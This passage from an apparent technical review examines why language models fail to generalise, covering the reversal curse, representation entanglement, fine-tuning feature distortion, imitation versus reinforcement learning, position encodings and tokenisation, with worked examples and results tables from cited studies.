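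This may explain why findings about such models conflict. *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) found that BERT, an early model that reads in both directions, was immune to the reversal curse. But *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites later analyses in which reading in both directions did not eliminate it. In *Distilling Directional Verification* (Seo and Lim, 2026), models that never trained on parent-to-child answers named the right child less than 3% of the time, even with any-order training. The paper's usual training method hides only the answer. If these models were trained this way, they never had to predict the child's name, and we would expect them to fail, given Coda-Forno and colleagues' result.

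However, left-to-right prediction doesn't make reversal impossible. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the ordinary objective and added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, but no reversed facts. Reversal accuracy in a billion-parameter model rose from near zero to 50%.

They explain this with a theorem about a one-layer transformer, in which gradient descent favours weights whose singular values have a small sum. Consider a simplified case with one couple, where training has taught the model that Alice's husband is Bob. We can write the learned associations as a matrix, with a column for the person in the question (Alice, then Bob) and a row for the person in the answer. Suppose the fact sets the link from Alice to Bob to 1, and the extra sentences set each person's link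 to themselves to 2. The rows are then (2, x) and (1, 2), where x is the untrained link from Bob to Alice. For x up to 4, the singular values add up to

√(17 − 2x + x²),

which is smallest at x = 1, so the model also learns the reverse link. Without the extra sentences, the rows are (0, x) and (1, 0), the sum is 1 + |x|, and x stays at zero.

The theorem assumes a helpful geometry, in which the vectors for "husband" and "wife" point in exactly opposite directions. Some of the added sentences also contain more information than they seem to, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which hints that the two relations cancel out.

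### Inconsistent and entangled concepts

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, attribute the reversal curse to the way transformers represent people and things. A transformer represents "Ada" in its lower layers when it reads the name, and in its upper layers when it is about to output the name. If the two representations differ, which Wang and Sun call inconsistency, a fact attached to one doesn't help when the model uses the other.

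They call the other problem entanglement. Training can't adjust the representation of one person directly. It changes shared weights, which also moves the representations of people with similar names. Suppose the hidden units for two people have activations α and β in the layer that forms their representations a and b. A training step of size η on a loss L changes a by

Δa = −η‖α‖² · ∂L/∂a − η(α · β) · ∂L/∂b.

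If α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), then ‖α‖² = 2 and α · β = 1. The update to a then weights b's gradient half as much as a's own.

To test these ideas, Wang and Sun trained transformers on artificial facts with six pairs of opposite relations. The training data included both directions of the facts about some entities, so the models could learn the rule, but only one direction of the facts about others. Wang and Sun then tested the models on the missing direction.

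| How the input names an entity | What the model predicts | Result on reversed facts |
|---|---|---|
| One learned vector | The entity | Succeeds (mean reciprocal rank 0.81 to 0.98) |
| Two tokens, each shared with other entities | The name | Fails (0% accuracy) |
| Two shared tokens | The model's own vector for the entity | Often succeeds, but less well in deeper models |
| Two shared tokens, with a memory layer | The model's own vector for the entity | Succeeds much more often |
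| Two shared tokens, with a memory layer | The name | Fails |

Mean reciprocal rank scores a right answer 1 if it is ranked first, 1/2 if it is ranked second, and so on, then averages the scores. The memory layer has a very large number of units but activates only a few at once, so the representations of different names hardly overlap. An ordinary recognition module with almost as many parameters did much worse, so extra capacity alone doesn't explain the improvement. Reversal also got worse when more entities shared each name token, as the entanglement account predicts.

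The evidence for inconsistency is less clear, because training a model to predict its own vector for an entity changes the objective as well as pushing the model to represent that entity consistently. Adding the memory layer is a better test of entanglement, because it improved results with the objective unchanged. The design also relies on knowing in advance where each entity's name is, which wouldn't be practical for ordinary text.

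### Two repairs for the same failure

The two accounts are compatible. When each entity had a single vector, Wang and Sun's models could reverse facts they had seen in only one direction, even though they were trained only to predict the entity at the end of each fact. So that objective can't be the whole cause of the failure to reverse facts. But a model also doesn't seem to need a shared representation of the two directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that in models that could reverse facts, the hidden states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and they found no consistent mapping from one to the other with a linear probe.

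A weakness of that measurement is that Coda-Forno and colleagues took the states just before the answer, where one state has to produce "Berta" and the other "Ada", so we would expect them to differ. But if both came from a single stored fact, they should still be closer to each other than to the states for unrelated facts, and the researchers found little sign of this.

A model can therefore answer reversed questions either by storing each fact twice or by representing each entity consistently enough to use one stored fact in both directions. Ordinary training on one direction achieves neither. Training on the reverse prediction can fix the failure by adding a second copy of each fact, without making the two directions share a representation. Wang and Sun's design fixes it by changing the geometry of the representations. Fixing the failure by changing either the objective or the geometry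 doesn't rule out the other as part of the cause.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

Optimisation can also damage a good representation. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of adapting a pretrained image network to a new task. Linear probing trains only a new final layer, while full fine-tuning changes all the weights.

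Their argument works in two dimensions. Suppose the right answer is y = 2x₁ + 2x₂, and pretraining has produced the feature b · x with b = (1, 1). The final layer multiplies this feature by a number v, so the ideal value is v = 2. All the training examples for the new task lie on the first axis, for example x = (1, 0) with y = 2.

Linear probing leaves b alone and learns v = 2, which is right everywhere. Fine-tuning starts from v = 0 and changes v and b together. Since x₂ is always zero in training, b₂ has no effect on the loss and stays at 1, while b₁ grows. With very small steps, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1. Training ends when v · b₁ = 2, which gives v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. The network has then learned

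y ≈ 2x₁ + 1.25x₂.

The fine-tuned model fits the training axis exactly, but gives 1.25 instead of 2 at (0, 1). Stopping early doesn't help, because v rises from 0 to 1.25 and never reaches 2. But if we first use linear probing to set v = 2, the training error is already zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing.

Real features are rarely perfect, so fine-tuning usually fits the new task better. Kumar and colleagues measured accuracy on ten image datasets that differed from the training images, such as photographs and paintings for a model trained on sketches. The table gives average accuracies in per cent.

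| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Fine-tuning did better than linear probing on the two OOD datasets that closely resembled the training images, which is consistent with the theory. Kumar and colleagues also confirmed the theory's prediction that fine-tuning changes the features of ID images more than those of OOD images. Both changes were 10 to 100 times smaller when they did linear probing before fine-tuning. This is good evidence that geometry mediates the effect of optimisation, because the data and the loss stayed the same and the features moved as predicted.

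The effect seems smaller in language models. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on mathematics and tested them on other tasks, such as science questions and following instructions. It added the penalty

λ · ‖U₀ᵀ(W − W₀)V₀‖²,

where W₀ and W are a weight matrix before and after training, the columns of U₀ and V₀ are the main singular directions of W₀, and λ sets the penalty's strength. This discourages changes along those directions, and it kept the hidden states closer to their original arrangement. For Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average score on the other tasks from 54.1 to 52.7, and the penalty brought it back to 53.4. For Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score from 41.6 to 43.3, and the penalty added only 0.1.

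### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Developers can fine-tune a model by having it imitate worked answers. Or they can use reinforcement learning (RL), where the model writes its own attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared the two using an 11-billion-parameter Llama model. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is the usual name for imitation.)

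In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. During training the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, but in the OOD test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the other task, the model followed directions through a city. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt stated the new rule each time. The table gives OOD accuracy in per cent.

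| Task | Starting model | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards shown in a picture | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from pictures | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL improved the card scores by only three or four points, so much of the difference between the two methods comes from imitation lowering the scores. A fall from 80.8% to 1.3% suggests that the model kept answering with compass directions whatever the prompt asked for. It may still have been able to navigate but no longer followed the instructions.

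*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) supports this reading. Varying the prompts during training was enough to make imitation work with new instructions. When the training answers also included written reasoning, imitation matched or beat RL in the paper's tests. This points to data coverage as the explanation, because a model that sees only one rule in training can answer correctly without reading it.

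Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that some earlier studies had stopped training too soon. The team trained models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. Scores on several other kinds of task fell at first, then rose above their starting level. After eight passes through the data, Qwen3-14B's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%. Training on low-quality solutions instead lowered the score to 38.4%. Weaker models gained less from the long solutions. Training on the long solutions also made the models more likely to answer harmful requests.

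One comparison separates the effect of optimisation from that of data coverage. With the same number of training steps, a model trained on eight passes through 2,500 problems scored 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while one trained on a single pass through 20,000 problems scored 46.8%. Repeating a small set until the model had learned it properly was therefore more useful than training on more varied data.

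Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that RL usually trains on more data than imitation does. Their RL run generated eight attempts per problem, while imitation normally uses one correct solution. When they trained a model by imitation on as many solutions as RL had used, including wrong ones, it did about as well as the RL model on tasks outside mathematics. It did better with a suitable mixture of sources. But 90% of the solutions in the best mixture came from a model already trained with RL, so the result doesn't show that imitation can do without RL.

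Some of the gap in that study may also come from answer formats. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the RL model scored 45.7% and one of the imitation models scored 1.1%. Most of the questions have ten options, so random guessing would score about 10%. The 1.1% score probably means the scoring program often couldn't find an answer in the expected form.

The objective may still matter. Imitation maximises log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to each target token. The gradient of log p is (1/p) · ∇p, so a token with a probability of 0.01 gets a hundred times the weight of one with a probability of 1. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, multiply each token's loss by p to cancel the 1/p factor, and report better generalisation on several difficult tests. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* tests the same change and reports that the average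 score on tasks outside mathematics rose by one point for Qwen2.5-7B but fell by two points for Llama 3.1 8B.

RL often helps in practice. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) found that adding it after imitation raised both ID and OOD accuracy, with the largest gains on OOD tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports that RL makes models less likely to copy common combinations from training when a task needs a new one. But Chu and colleagues' simple contrast between RL and imitation doesn't hold in general, since imitation can generalise about as far with enough varied data and training. These comparisons changed the data, the length of training or the objective without separately controlling the geometry, so they don't show whether these changes affect generalisation by changing the geometry.

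### Position encodings and longer inputs

Attention by itself has little information about word order, so most language models add a position encoding. A common type rotates pairs of coordinates by an angle that grows with a token's position, which makes attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. Suppose one pair rotates by 0.001 radians per token. In training texts of 2,048 tokens, the angle between two tokens never exceeds about 2 radians, but in a text of 8,192 tokens it can reach about 8. The longer text therefore produces angles that did not occur in training. If this causes errors, the cause is geometric, because the unfamiliar length changes the angles between the vectors that attention compares.

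Researchers can test whether unfamiliar positions cause failures on longer texts by training a model on short texts whose position numbers come from a much wider range, with gaps between them. If the model then handles longer texts, unfamiliar positions must have caused the earlier failures. If it still fails, the cause may be that attention spreads over more tokens, or that longer problems need more steps. The small models that Zhao and colleagues trained on strings of letters also did badly on strings shorter than those in training. Unfamiliar positions can't explain that failure, because a shorter string contains no new positions or distances.

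Position encodings don't explain the reversal curse either. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) found the same failure in small transformers with relative position encodings and with none. The failure also persisted in networks of different depths.

### How tokens divide numbers and names

Tokenisation can make a simple task harder to learn. Some models split numbers into groups of up to three digits from the left, so 1234 becomes "123" and "4", while 234 stays whole. The 4 is in the units column in both numbers, but it is a separate token in one and part of a larger token in the other. Larger tokens also increase the number of possible sums. Adding two single digits with a possible carry has 200 cases, while adding two three-digit groups with a possible carry has two million. A model that doesn't learn the pattern within the groups would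 need examples of far more cases.

But tokenisation can't explain all of GPT-4's errors in base 9, because worked examples in the prompt corrected most of them without changing how the tokeniser split the numbers. It also isn't the only reason misspelt words are difficult, since typos also changed the hidden states of Suresh and colleagues' small model, whose tokens are single characters.

Wang and Sun's experiment shows how tokenisation can affect a model through the geometry of its representations. Their transformers could reverse facts when each entity had its own vector, which is like giving it its own token, but not when entities had two-token names with shared parts. Wang and Sun restored the ability, using the same names, by changing how the model represented the entities and what it predicted. The shared tokens therefore caused the failure at least partly through the representations.

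### More reasoning with the same weights

If extra reasoning corrects a model's answer, the weights must already have contained enough information to find the right one. McCoy and colleagues' tests of o1-preview suggest that reasoning reduces the effect of unfamiliarity but does not remove it.

A model could work around the reversal curse by listing possible children and checking each one in the direction it can answer. Seo and Lim did something similar with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. To find a parent's child, they took 64 candidate names and measured the probability each model gave the parent's name after "[child]'s parent is". The name with the highest average score was a correct child 87.9% of the time. Scoring the children's names directly found a correct child 73.4% of the time, even with a correction for how common each name is. When the wrong names resembled the right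 one, the figures fell to 71.3% and 55.9%.

The models therefore stored many of these relationships in a form they could use in only one direction. The method follows Bayes' rule by working backwards from the forward probabilities. But Seo and Lim included the right name on each list, whereas a model reasoning alone would first have to generate it. That may be why reasoning recovered only some of the facts that Calderon and colleagues' models had stored but couldn't recall directly.

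If a model corrects an error when it writes out its reasoning, missing knowledge did not cause the error. Bad geometry still could have, because the written steps may let the model avoid a badly arranged representation without correcting it.

### What would exclude each rival

For each rival explanation, the table lists an observation that would rule it out as the sole cause of a failure. It may still be a partial cause even then.

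| Rival | Observation that would exclude it | Has anyone observed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data coverage | Models with the same training data fail differently | Yes, in image classifiers and small transformers |
| Left-to-right prediction | A model learns to reverse facts with the objective unchanged and no reversed copies of those facts | Yes: Wang and Sun, with one vector per entity, and Ma and colleagues, in half of cases |
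| Inconsistent or entangled concepts | A model reverses facts although its representations remain inconsistent or entangled | Partly: Coda-Forno and colleagues found separate states for the two directions, but did not measure entanglement |
| Feature distortion in fine-tuning | OOD accuracy falls just as far when the features are preserved | No for images; in language models, preserving the main weight directions helped only slightly |
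| Imitation instead of RL | Imitation generalises as far as RL when it gets as much data | Yes: Hou and colleagues, though their best data came mostly from an RL-trained model |
| Position encoding | The failure persists without it, or on inputs with no new positions | Yes, for the reversal curse and for strings shorter than those in training |
| Attention spreading over long inputs | Errors remain after attention scores are adjusted for length | Yes for tracking variables; mostly no for retrieving a marked item |
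| Tokenisation | The failure disappears while the tokens stay the same | Yes, for most base-9 sums and for Wang and Sun's reversed facts |
| Too little reasoning | Errors remain after extended reasoning | Yes: the strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested still missed 11% or 12% of facts |
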